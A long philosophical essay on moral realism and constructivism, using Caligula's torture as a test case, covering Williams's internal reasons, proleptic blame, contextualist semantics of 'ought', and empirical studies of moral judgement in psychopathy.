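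Parfit concedes that it would count strongly against our normative beliefs if evolution had produced most of them, but argues that it didn't. Chappell finds this puzzling, because if evolution didn't produce them, some other natural process did, and it is hard to see why that should be more reassuring. He thinks the important question is whether the process gave us a psychology that fits the truths about value. People with such a psychology can have moral knowledge even if they can't prove that they have it. It is a problem if our way of thinking reaches the truth only by luck, but not if we are merely lucky to have a reliable way of thinking.

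This seems to be a good defence of realism, but it gives little support to the first premise of the argument from villains. Street agrees that pain is bad, at least from the standpoint of creatures like us. She and the realist disagree about whether it would still be bad if nobody's values counted against it. Someone can be nearly certain that pain is bad rather than good, as Chappell is, and have no idea which of them is right.

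### Whether our concern for victims should depend on realism

Another objection to realism is moral. Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, points out that we judge people partly by what would make them give up their commitments. A man who looks after his partner, but would stop if the partner put on weight, is a nasty brute even if the partner never does. A more extreme example is a baseball fan who says that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight. If he meant it, he would be a terrible person to rely on.

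Hayward thinks many realists believe something equally bad. His target is non-naturalism, the kind of realism on which moral facts are not part of the natural world and don't cause anything. In *Responses*, Parfit writes that without irreducibly normative facts nothing would matter, since we would have no reason to care about anything. But because these facts cause nothing, they could be absent while your partner's pain felt exactly the same. Hayward thinks abandoning your partner because these facts were absent would be as deep a betrayal as abandoning her because the Mets lost.

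The objection is just as forceful in Caligula's dungeon. A visitor who hears the screams surely shouldn't have to establish that there are non-natural facts before helping. Erdur also argues that it is a moral mistake to ground our obligations in an independent moral reality. But she doesn't side with Street. Asked whether what we ought to do depends on our attitudes or holds independently of them, she answers "Neither". In a popular essay, she recommends that we give up such overarching stories and stand firm in our own convictions. Her position is at least even-handed, because on Street's theory the visitor's reason to help also depends on a further fact, that helping follows from his own values.

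Parfit's comparison of moral truths with arithmetic in *Normativity* suggests one reply. There is no possible world in which 5 + 3 isn't 8, and if suffering is bad, there is no possible world in which it feels just the same but isn't bad. So the realist isn't imagining a situation in which your partner's pain doesn't matter. Parfit adds in *Responses* that normative truths have no weighty implications about what exists. Similarly, mathematicians needn't worry that arithmetic might be false because there are no numbers. But Hayward's worry is that we might be wrong about these truths, not that they might have been different. A mathematician can know that a conjecture is necessarily true if it is true at all, and still wonder whether it is true.

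A better reply comes from Mark Schroeder, who isn't a non-naturalist and thinks we can explain in non-normative terms what it is for something to matter. But in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, he says he is more confident that some things matter than he is in his theory, and would give up the theory if the two conflicted. A non-naturalist could take the same attitude. If he stopped believing in non-natural facts, he could decide that he had been wrong about what mattering requires, and go on looking after his partner.

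He would then have to be less certain of his theory. Let M be the claim that the prisoner's suffering matters and N the claim that there are non-natural normative facts. If the visitor to the dungeon is 99.9 per cent sure of M but only 90 per cent sure of N, he must think there is at least a 9.9 per cent chance that M is true and N is false, because

P(M ∧ ¬N) ≥ P(M) − P(N) = 0.999 − 0.9 = 0.099.

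So he can't be certain that suffering matters only if there are non-natural facts. Parfit was less tentative. Schroeder quotes his remark that he, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross would have wasted much of their lives if normative truths were reducible to other truths.

In *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?*, Golub (2021) argues that no version of the moral objection is likely to succeed. The objection doesn't affect what Golub calls minimal realism, which treats the realist's claims as moral claims. On this view, to say that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it is just to condemn torture in that situation too. But Gibbard could presumably agree, since he can plan not to torture people even in a world where everyone approves. A minimal realist escapes Hayward's objection but has little left to disagree with Gibbard about.

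### What Caligula could learn

Suppose realism is true, and an oracle that Caligula trusts tells him that he has conclusive reason to stop. The critics described him as fully informed, but they must have meant about ordinary facts, such as how much his victims suffer. If they had included facts about reasons, they would have had to decide in advance whether realism was true.

If Caligula accepts the oracle's news as a judgement about what to do, he now judges both that he has conclusive reason to torture and that he has conclusive reason not to. He is then no longer coherent and must give up one of the judgements. If he instead takes the news as information about torture, like the temperature of the irons, he can believe the oracle, remain coherent and carry on torturing.

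A realist will say that the second Caligula hasn't really understood the oracle, and that the truth doesn't depend on his reaction anyway. Parfit distinguishes the question "What shall I do?", which asks for a decision, from "What should I do?", which may have a true answer. Even the wisest adviser can't answer the first question for someone else. On this view, realism was supposed to explain why Caligula is mistaken, whatever he decides, not to make his decision for him.

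### Disagreement in truth and disagreement in action

Some forms of realism may not even imply that the ideally coherent Caligula is mistaken. Suppose our attitudes make the word "good" refer to a natural property N, while another community's very different attitudes make it refer to another property, N*. The two communities would then mean different things by "good", so they would be talking past each other and neither would be making a mistake. Street considered a theory of this kind and refused to call it realist.

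Williamson (2021) replies in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* that the same is true of "water" in a well-known thought experiment. The word refers to H₂O on Earth, but on an imaginary planet called Twin Earth it refers to a liquid that looks and tastes the same and has a different chemical structure. The inhabitants of the two planets talk past each other when they use the word, but nobody concludes that the chemistry of water depends on what people think. Similarly, our attitudes may explain why "good" refers to N without affecting which things have N.

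Williamson calls such properties parochial, meaning they are of only local interest. When a leopard chases an impala, catching it would be good for the leopard and bad for the impala. Both animals would be right to see it that way, and what will nourish or kill an animal doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

Williamson also has a quicker argument for realism. He treats facts as identical if they hold in exactly the same possible situations. So if torturing people for fun is necessarily wrong, the fact that it is wrong is the same as the fact that 7 is prime, which doesn't depend on our values. He admits that this sounds strange. This argument also can't support the first premise of the argument from villains, because it assumes a stronger version of that premise.

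Suppose that our word "ought" refers to a property that acts of torture never have, and that Caligula's word refers to a property that acts have when they cause as much suffering as possible. When we say that he ought to stop and he says that he ought to continue, we are both right. This counts as realism by Street's official definition, but Caligula has made no mistake. Williamson doesn't claim that moral words work this way. He allows that people everywhere may use them for the same properties, and that moral thinkers may gradually free themselves from local bias, as physicists have.

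Williamson returned to these points in his book *Good as Usual* (2025). Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants nearly all of them, including that both communities may know many truths about value. But he thinks a practical disagreement remains. Suppose that in our sense we ought to kill one person to save five, and in the other community's sense we ought not to. Neither community has said anything false, but they still can't agree on whether to kill the one person.

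The same problem can arise for a single person who knows both sets of facts. Write O for our "ought" and O* for Caligula's, and suppose he has learned to use both words:

- O(release the prisoner)
- O*(torture the prisoner)

These claims are consistent, because O and O* are different properties, but he can't act on both. If we tell him that he ought to be guided by O, he will agree, and point out that he ought* to be guided by O*.

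A realist might add that O is the more natural property, meaning that it marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities have different words for "tasty", and one happens to pick out foods that contain a particular chemical element. We wouldn't conclude that the people who use that word have better taste in food.

The realist could also say that anyone who knows what he ought to do has settled what to do, which is how the first Caligula took the oracle's news. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it describes one more fact, Caligula will have a counterpart concept, settled*. If it means that the person has committed himself to acting, then something besides knowledge of a fact has answered the question of what to do. He concludes that the problem remains for every view except those that explain judging what we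 ought to do in terms of deciding what to do, as Gibbard's planning theory does.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks judgements about reasons state facts, which includes both Street and the realist. On Street's theory it is a fact that torture follows from Caligula's values, and he could in principle ask what to do about that fact. But he is unlikely to ask, because those values already move him. The realist's facts have no such connection with what Caligula cares about, so he can know them all and still go on torturing people.

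## Internal reasons and what can be said to an unmoved wrongdoer

Bernard Williams thought that if Caligula could know every fact about what he ought to do and still go on torturing people, those facts couldn't give him any reason to stop. Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979) distinguishes two ways of reading the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the person has some motive that doing it would serve, while on the external reading it can be true whatever their motives are. Williams suspected that no external claim is ever true, and Street's constructivism owes a good deal to this view.

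Williams states the condition more exactly in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995). A person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has". These motivations include desires, loyalties, projects and habits of feeling, and they needn't be selfish.

### What deliberation can do

Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, and the bottle he takes for gin contains petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to drink the petrol, although he thinks he does. Sound deliberation therefore involves correcting false beliefs. It can also involve finding means to an end, choosing the most convenient or pleasant of several means, scheduling aims so that one can achieve them all, and deciding which matters most when one can't. It can make a vague aim definite, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening works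 out what would entertain him. Deliberation also uses imagination, because someone who pictures a plan more concretely may lose his desire for it or acquire a new one.

Williams's test case is a man who treats his wife badly and sees no reason to stop. He may well have a reason he has missed. Perhaps he thinks she enjoys his jokes about her, or he wants a peaceful home and hasn't noticed that he is the one disturbing it. If sound deliberation would lead him from his existing motives to treating her better, he already has a reason to do so, even if he denies it. But suppose he knows exactly how unhappy she is, has imagined it clearly, and doesn't care. Williams calls him a hard case and concludes that he has no reason to be nicer to her.

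It is difficult to be sure that a real person is a hard case. When someone who needs medicine insists that he has no interest in his health, we may still say that he has a reason to take it, because we think that at some level he must want to be well. Williams also saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, so it is often unclear what a person could reach by deliberating. Critics who use Caligula as a counterexample remove this uncertainty by stipulating that he is ideally coherent and still unmoved.

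Williams's condition doesn't by itself rule out the Kantian view. Bagnoli (2025), in *The Predicament of Temporality*, points out that the word "sound" softens the disagreement, since a person can have a reason that he would discover only by deliberating in ways he hasn't yet tried. If sound deliberation led everyone to the moral law, everyone would have an internal reason to obey it. Williams doubted that it does, and Bagnoli reports that he asked why a rational agent should think of himself as a lawmaker and a citizen of an imaginary republic.

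### The argument against external reasons

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army because his ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family wouldn't withdraw their claim if they learned that nothing in his motives could lead him to enlist, so they mean it externally. Williams argues roughly as follows that such claims are never true:

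1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain why he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally.
3. So an external reason could explain his enlisting only if he came to believe in it and acquired a new motive by doing so.
4. He would have to acquire the motive by deliberating correctly, not because his family's speeches had stirred him.
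5. But deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could take him from those to enlisting, his reason would be internal after all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) objects that the word "could" in the first step of such arguments is ambiguous. It might mean only that Owen would enlist for that reason if he were rational or virtuous. The first step is then plausible, but Owen might fail to be moved precisely because he lacks a desire that a rational or virtuous person would have. Or it might mean that Owen could come to enlist for that reason starting from his actual psychology, in which case the first step already assumes that reasons depend on motives.

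This objection seems fair, and it lets a realist say that Caligula has a reason to stop because he would stop if he were virtuous. But the realist then has to accept that someone can have a reason he would never act on, however well he reasoned from his own values.

The realist also has to explain why the Wingraves are wrong about Owen when we are right about Caligula. He can say that family tradition isn't a reason to join the army, and that the agony an act would cause is a reason not to do it. Most people, though not the Wingraves, would agree with him.

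### Cruelty without irrationality

Williams allows us to tell an unmoved man that he is inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, and that things would be a lot nicer if he changed. But on his view we can't truly tell the man that he has a reason to change. Someone who insists on saying so seems to be accusing the man of irrationality, and Williams calls this "bluff" once the speaker has given up looking for support in the man's own motives.

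Williams compared the internalist's attitude to that of an imaginative adviser who takes the words "If I were you" seriously. In *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, Queloz (2024) explains that such an adviser works out what counts as a reason for the other person without adopting it himself, much as an actor can take on Menelaus's rage. Such an adviser would probably tell Caligula to pay the guards on time. If Seneca tells him, "If I were you, I'd release the prisoners," Seneca is speaking from his own concerns rather than Caligula's.

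In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon objects that the criticisms Williams permits, such as calling the husband callous, already include the one he forbids, that the husband is missing a reason to treat his wife better. To call him callous is to say that his wife's unhappiness should move him but doesn't. If her unhappiness counts in favour of treating her better, it is a reason to do so. Scanlon can still agree that the husband isn't irrational, because he uses that word for people who fail to respond to what they themselves accept as reasons.

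A defender of Williams can reply that a callous man lacks a concern, which is different from overlooking a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea of Nomy Arpaly's, that someone can deserve blame because his act comes from a character that lacks certain concerns. On this view, when we call the husband callous, we describe what he doesn't care about and express our disapproval of his indifference. We can call Caligula cruel in the same way, even though he notices his victims' pain and probably pays close attention to it.

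Scanlon could answer that we think the man ought to have this concern, and don't just dislike its absence. That is probably what most people mean when they call someone callous. The reply to Scanlon shows that Williams can call people callous without contradicting himself, but not that he means the same thing by it as everyone else.

### Blaming someone who doesn't care

Williams saw that his view makes blame puzzling, in a passage Gardner quotes in *Why Blame?*. We can blame a man for neglecting his wife even though he has no motive to be concerned about her, so if blame implies that he had a reason, it seems to imply that he had an external one. Gardner replies that there are external reasons, which he assumes without argument, and that blame doesn't always need them. For example, we blame people for missing the last train home when they wanted to catch it. That is true, but it doesn't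 help with the husband, who never wanted to treat his wife well.

Williams's own solution is that blame can help to create the reason it refers to. He calls such blame "proleptic", meaning that it treats the reason as already existing, in anticipation. Suppose the husband respects his sister, and she tells him that he had a reason to be kinder. This may not have been true when he was unkind. But he wants people he respects to respect him, so once he knows what she expects, he has a reason to be kinder from now on.

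Blame can give a wrongdoer a reason to act well only if he wants the respect of people who object to what he does. The Mafioso wants his boss's respect, so if he spares his friend, the boss's blame may give him a reason to go back and kill the friend.

Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, thinks this kind of blame is also too shallow. If the husband is kinder only to please his sister, he still doesn't see why his wife's unhappiness matters. Bagley contrasts this with a scene in E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox, who has had a mistress, turns away his wife Margaret's sister for having had a lover. Margaret is furious. She wants him to see that he has done what her sister did, not to repent just to keep the peace.

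Bagley thinks that anger like Margaret's makes sense when there is no settled answer to what the wrongdoer would conclude by deliberating soundly. Several conclusions may be open to the wrongdoer, and blaming him is a way of pushing him towards one of them. The Mafioso could be in this position if his pity for his friend is more than a passing impulse. There would then be some point in the friend's mother shouting at him.

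There would be no point in shouting at Caligula. As Barros notes, he doesn't want other people's esteem, so Williams's mechanism has nothing to work on. He also has no sound deliberative route to caring about his victims. Bagley thinks it is worse than futile to keep demanding recognition from someone like this, because it gives him a kind of power over the person who is waiting for it. Contempt is more fitting. (Whether psychopaths are blameworthy may depend partly on whether they are hard cases too.)

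But blame can be pointless and still be deserved. Gardner distinguishes blaming someone from reproaching him. A reproach is an action, so we can judge it by its results, but blame is an attitude, and we judge attitudes by whether they fit their objects. A belief, for example, isn't less credible because it keeps you awake at night. If Gardner is right, Williams has explained why it is useless to reproach Caligula, but hasn't shown that Caligula doesn't deserve blame.

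Barros borrows the idea of "detached" blame from the philosopher Elinor Mason. Someone who blames Caligula in this way is showing other people which values she stands by, rather than trying to communicate with him.

### Markovits's attempt to reach everyone

Julia Markovits agrees with Williams that our reasons depend on our own ends, but she argues that everyone, including Caligula, has internal reasons to be moral. In *Moral Reason* (2014), she ties a person's reasons to the ends he would have if he were procedurally rational, which means roughly that his ends would be consistent and would support one another, whatever they were about. In outline, the argument is this:

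1. A rational person needs some justification for the ends he pursues, including those he pursues for their own sake.
2. His ends are worth pursuing because they matter to him, and he matters.
3. So he must value himself as an end.
4. Nothing relevant distinguishes him from other people who have ends, so he must value them as ends too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her related view that reasons for action have no counterpart to foundational beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs. If she is right, no end is exempt from the demand for justification.

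The argument is attractive because it doesn't require Caligula to accept any fact independent of his values. But the second step closely resembles Korsgaard's argument from a person's ends to the value of his humanity, and Gibbard's Caligula can resist it in the same way, because he pursues suffering for its own sake. If Markovits asks him to justify this end, he can ask why her justification may stop at humanity when his may not stop at suffering.

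The fourth step depends on the idea that drawing arbitrary distinctions is irrational. That isn't obviously a rule of procedure. Someone who collects only Peruvian stamps may have no justification for ignoring Bolivian ones, but he isn't irrational. If Markovits says that people matter more than stamps, she is right, but Caligula can disagree and still have consistent ends.

If she were right, nobody would be a hard case. Bagley concludes, surprisingly, that we should then blame wrongdoers more gently. Their crimes would result from mistakes in deliberation, and someone who makes such a mistake seems to need guidance or pity more than hostility.

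### What it means to say that Caligula ought to stop

Even if Caligula has no reason to stop, we might still say that he ought to. Williams left it open how "ought" is related to "has a reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Hitler to show what is at stake. Three claims conflict:

- Genocide is wrong for anyone, whatever he wants.
- If an act is wrong for someone, he has a reason not to do it.
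- He has a reason not to do it only if not doing it would serve some desire of his.

In 1972 Philippa Foot rejected the second claim. On her view, Hitler's crimes could be wrong even if he had no reason to refrain from them.

If the truth of an "ought" claim depends on someone's values, we need to know whose. Suppose Seneca says, "Caligula ought not to torture," and Caligula denies it. Four possible answers give different results:

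| Whose values count | What Seneca is saying | Is Seneca right? | Is Caligula right to deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caligula's | Caligula's values rule out torture | No | Yes |
| The speaker's, as part of the meaning | Seneca's values rule out torture | Yes | Yes, but he is talking about his own values |
| The speaker's, as the test of truth | Caligula ought not to torture | Yes, by Seneca's values | Yes, by Caligula's values |
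| Those of whoever is judging | Caligula ought not to torture | Yes, if Seneca is judging | Yes, if Caligula is judging |

Street's theory implies that only Caligula's values determine what reasons he has. If only his values also determine whether Seneca's moral condemnation of him is correct, then Seneca has simply made a mistake, which seems a strange thing to say.

Indexical contextualism is the view that the speaker's values are part of the meaning of "ought". It treats "ought" like "today". If I say that today is sunny, and you say a year later that today is not sunny, we can both be right because we are talking about different days. Barros takes two objections to this view from Paul Boghossian. One is that Seneca and Caligula would no longer be disagreeing. The other is that Seneca's condemnation would only describe his own standards, and Caligula could cheerfully accept that description.

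Barros prefers non-indexical contextualism, on which Seneca and Caligula are talking about the same claim, but each speaker's values determine whether he is right. Seneca says that Caligula ought not to torture and Caligula denies it, so they contradict each other. But the claim is true relative to Seneca's values and false relative to Caligula's, so neither is mistaken by the standard that applies to him.

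Boghossian thinks this is incoherent. If Seneca believes p, he must think that p is true and that ¬p is false. He must then think that anyone who believes ¬p, including Caligula, is mistaken.

Barros offers two replies. The first comes from Berit Brogaard, who distinguishes the truth of a claim from the truth of someone's statement of it. "John is a firefighter" may have been true when someone said it in 1995, but it doesn't follow that John is a firefighter now. Similarly, Seneca can admit that Caligula's statement is true by the standard that governs it without concluding that Caligula ought to torture. The second reply is to call Caligula's statement false but "accurate", meaning that it is true by his own standard. These replies probably make the view coherent, but accuracy in this sense counts for little, since any sincere fanatic with consistent values can make accurate statements.

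Barros also thinks that non-indexical contextualism suits constructivism, on the grounds that both evaluate an agent from his own standpoint. This confuses the speaker with the person being judged. They are the same when Caligula says that he ought to torture, but not when Seneca says that Caligula ought to stop. In the second case, non-indexical contextualism applies Seneca's values, whereas Street's theory applies Caligula's.

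A Humean could avoid the clash by holding that Caligula's reasons depend on his own values, while what he morally ought to do depends on the speaker's. Seneca could then truly say that Caligula ought to stop but has no reason to. This is close to Foot's position, and it seems to be roughly what Williams needs to say about the husband.

The remaining view in the table is John MacFarlane's assessor relativism, on which the judge's values determine whether a statement is accurate. No single judge can therefore count both Seneca and Caligula as accurate. Barros rejects this view partly because a statement's truth would change whenever someone with different values assessed it.

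### Stopping someone without persuading him

Seneca can unlock the dungeon without settling any of this. Barros asks what right we have to stop a man from doing what he has most reason to do, and answers that stopping him is our action, so we should judge it by our values. Seneca's reason for stopping Caligula is the prisoners' agony, which doesn't have to be a reason for Caligula too.

An argument meant to persuade Caligula would have to start from something he accepts, but a justification for stopping him would not. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described an "objective" attitude that we can take towards people we have given up reasoning with. Barros quotes Strawson's remark about such a person: "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

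Barros adds that a wrongdoer far away bothers us less because he interferes less with what we value. On this account, Seneca seems to be protecting his own plans. If Seneca cares about the prisoners themselves, a dungeon in a distant province should trouble him as much as one nearby, even if he can do less about it.

On this account, Caligula's own values also justify him in having Seneca arrested. A realist will say that only Seneca is really justified. The Humean can't say this in the realist's sense, but he can point out that Seneca has no reason to treat the plan to save the prisoners and the plan to save the torture as equally good.

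We may use force to protect Caligula's victims even if we can't justify it to him in terms he could accept. It is reasonable to ask a government for that kind of justification when its citizens disagree about taxes. But if the requirement applied to Caligula, the most thoroughly cruel people would be the ones we were least entitled to stop. We may still owe him a trial and an explanation, since he can understand both.

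The prisoners' agony justifies only what it takes to protect them. It would justify taking away Caligula's irons and locking him up, and perhaps killing him if nothing else would work. It wouldn't justify hurting him once he was harmless, and anyone who thinks he deserves to suffer needs a separate argument for that.

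## What experiments show about moral judgement in psychopathy

Williams's hard case knows exactly how unhappy his wife is and doesn't care. Philosophers looking for real people like him have often turned to psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Psychopaths seemed to reason well and to know right from wrong without caring about it. If so, they are real amoralists, people who understand moral claims but are not moved by them, and critics of Kant no longer need an example as far-fetched as Caligula.

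Doctors have usually described psychopathy differently. Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* traces the idea of a purely moral incapacity back to the physician Benjamin Rush, who wrote in 1786 about people who couldn't tell right from wrong but kept their other mental abilities. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern diagnosis, compared the condition to colour-blindness. He thought one of his patients could repeat the words other people use about good and evil but didn't understand them and had no way of realising this.

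A man who knows that cruelty is wrong but doesn't care isn't blind to its wrongness, so the two descriptions are incompatible. Psychologists have tried to find out which one fits psychopaths better by asking them for moral judgements.

### Who counts as a psychopath

The standard test for psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. An assessor interviews the person for 60 to 90 minutes, reads his file, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 traits, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, counted prisoners as psychopaths if they scored 30 or more and as non-psychopaths if they scored 20 or less. Researchers in the Netherlands have used a cut-off of 26, so their psychopathic groups can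 include people who would not qualify in American studies.

The traits fall into two broad groups: how a person feels and deals with others, including glibness, shallow emotions and lack of remorse, and an impulsive and antisocial way of life. Only four of the 20 items are mainly about missing feeling or conscience: lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness and refusing to accept responsibility. Someone who scored 0 on all four could still score 2 on each of the other 16, for a total of 32. The checklist would class him as a psychopath even though he is a poor example of a man who doesn't care.

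Outside prisons and hospitals, researchers mostly use questionnaires on which people rate themselves. A student who scores high on one of these might score well below 30 on Hare's checklist.

### Hitting people and wearing pyjamas

The experiment that did most to persuade philosophers used the moral/conventional task, a test designed for children. The psychologist Elliot Turiel asked schoolchildren whether hitting another child, or wearing pyjamas to school, would be all right if there were no rule against it. Most thought hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be more acceptable. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, lists four ways in which people are supposed to treat moral wrongs differently from breaches of convention: they think that moral wrongs are more serious, that no authority can make them permissible, that they are wrong at other times and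 places too, and that they are wrong because they hurt someone. Children as young as three seem to draw the distinction.

In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair reported giving the task to psychopaths. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals legally classed as having psychopathic disorder. They failed to draw the distinction properly. Blair thought the cause was a lack of empathy. Someone who feels nothing for a child who gets hit may not see why hitting is different from breaking a dress code.

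Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out, however, that Blair's sample was small and that the patients tended to deny that any of the acts was acceptable, whoever allowed it. This is surprising, because a man who was blind to morality might be expected to treat hitting as a breach of the rules, which would be fine if the teacher permitted it. Instead, the patients treated breaches of the rules as if they were moral wrongs. They may have lacked empathy, or they may have just wanted to convince the hospital that they had learned to respect rules.

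Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, designed a version of the task that made this strategy less useful. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and healthy people outside prison. In a forced-choice format, participants had to sort the acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so someone who condemned everything equally to make a good impression would misclassify the conventional ones.

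A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, but his IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits helped to predict it. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to infer that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. This doesn't imply that psychopaths understand morality as well as anyone else, but it removes much of the support for the claim that they don't understand it.

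Philosophers have relied on the earlier result for much longer than they should have. Sackris found that 1,670 works had cited Blair's article since 2010, and 769 of them contained the word "philosophy". Philosophers have used the supposed moral incapacity of psychopaths to argue both for and against the view that wrongdoing involves a failure of reason.

Sackris also doubts that the task measures anything important. He argues that people make moral judgements with the same general ability they use for other judgements, so a psychopath has no separate moral faculty to lose. Even if he is wrong about that, the scoring has a problem. Many people think that spitting on a stranger's grave would be wrong even if the law allowed it, but would find it hard to name anyone it hurts. If an act can have some of the four marks of a moral wrong without the others, someone may disagree with the experimenter's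 categories without being confused about morality.

### Would you push the man?

Another group of experiments uses dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, you can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. In the other, you can save them by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable. Psychologists call dilemmas like the footbridge "personal" because the harm involves physical contact. If emotion makes people reluctant to push, psychopaths should be more willing to do it.

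Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, gave seven impersonal and 14 personal dilemmas to three groups of Dutch men: 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal harms, and the groups didn't differ significantly on either kind. The psychopaths did seem less emotional than the others. When everyone did a stressful task, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths.

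Cima and colleagues take this to show what their title states. The title overstates the evidence, partly because the study included only 14 psychopaths. In four of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths were more willing to cause it by 20 to 40 percentage points, but in so small a group such gaps could easily be due to chance. Their average checklist score was also about 27, which Young and colleagues would have called intermediate.

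Another problem is that the experimenters asked "Would you…?", which someone can answer without making a moral judgement. He might say that he would push the man off the bridge and also think it wrong. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked French university students about choice and judgement separately, and psychopathic traits made a difference only to what the students would choose. Similar answers to "Would you…?" are therefore rather indirect evidence of whether psychopaths know right from wrong.

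Other researchers have found different results with similar dilemmas. In a 2012 study of 48 prisoners, Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopaths were more willing than others to sacrifice one person in impersonal dilemmas, and that psychopaths with little anxiety were also more willing in personal ones. But a Dutch team led by the psychiatrist Ronald Rijnders found no significant difference between 24 psychopathic patients and 28 guards and nurses from the same hospitals. Dolan (2024) reports in *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths* that the more impulsive patients were less willing to cause avoidable harm with their own hands. The team also gave the patients oxytocin, a hormone it expected to affect their choices, but it made no difference.

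Even a clear difference between psychopaths' answers and other people's would be hard to interpret. Utilitarians also defend killing one person to save five, and they aren't usually considered morally blind. Psychopaths might give the same answer because they don't mind pushing someone to their death, but the answer alone doesn't show that this is their reason.

### Forgiving accidents

Young and colleagues looked for a difference in cases where emotion and intention favour opposite judgements. They gave 48 short stories to 20 psychopaths and 25 non-psychopaths in a Wisconsin prison. In one, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" in her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and her friend dies. In another version, the container is labelled "toxic" and Grace believes the label, but the powder is sugar and her friend is fine. The prisoners rated what Grace did from 1 (forbidden)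 to 7 (acceptable).

| What happens | Psychopaths' average rating | Non-psychopaths' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Attempted harm that fails | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| No harm, and none intended | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The two groups agreed closely except about accidents, which psychopaths judged more leniently. The difference between the groups' averages was only borderline statistically significant, but it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories, and 15 of the 20 psychopaths were more lenient than the average non-psychopath. Another 19 prisoners with intermediate scores answered much like the non-psychopaths.

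Young and colleagues suggest that most people blame Grace a little because her friend's death upsets them, even though she meant no harm. Psychopaths, on this account, are less upset, so they judge her by her intention. Another possibility is that psychopaths pay less attention to information that conflicts with what they are already focusing on. Once they have read that Grace meant no harm, they may give little thought to the death.

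On either explanation, this is a strange moral defect, because Grace had no reason to doubt the label and a fair-minded judge might well acquit her. Young and colleagues acknowledge that forgiving her is in a sense the more rational response. Young children, who are still learning to understand other people's intentions, judge accidents more harshly than adults do. Someone who forgives Grace because he has thought carefully about her point of view would give the same rating as someone who doesn't care about her friend.

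### Putting the studies together

In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 studies that had a total of 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas like the trolley problem. Others followed the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and tested moral reasoning by asking, for example, which considerations matter when a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg ranked answers that appeal to general principles, such as human rights, above those that appeal to self-interest.

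The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For dilemmas it was 0.16. For moral reasoning it was 0.10, which wasn't statistically significant. To see how weak this is, suppose that we divide people into a more and a less psychopathic half, and also into halves that give more and less unusual answers. If both traits follow a bell curve, the share of the more psychopathic half who also belong to the half with more unusual answers is

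½ + arcsin(0.14)/π ≈ 0.545.

With no relationship at all it would be 0.5.

Even this may be an overestimate, since the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Results also varied a great deal between studies. On the other hand, a severe deficit in the small number of people who score above 30 might barely show up in the combined result, because only about a tenth of the participants were in prisons or psychiatric institutions. Most of the rest were students or members of the public who had filled in questionnaires. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that the type of sample mattered, but they had few studies of offenders to compare.

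Total scores may also hide differences between psychopathic traits. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 study, found that the checklist's four narrower groups of traits were related to moral decisions in opposing ways. If callousness pushes people towards one answer and impulsiveness towards another, the two effects could cancel out in the total score.

Marshall and colleagues separately examined questionnaires about which considerations people think are relevant to moral questions. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether anyone gets hurt, with a correlation of −0.26, and somewhat less weight to fairness, purity and authority. So they seem to differ from others more in how much harm matters to them than in how well they can reason about it. Marshall and colleagues don't treat these differences as deficits, and people can reasonably disagree about what matters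 in morality.

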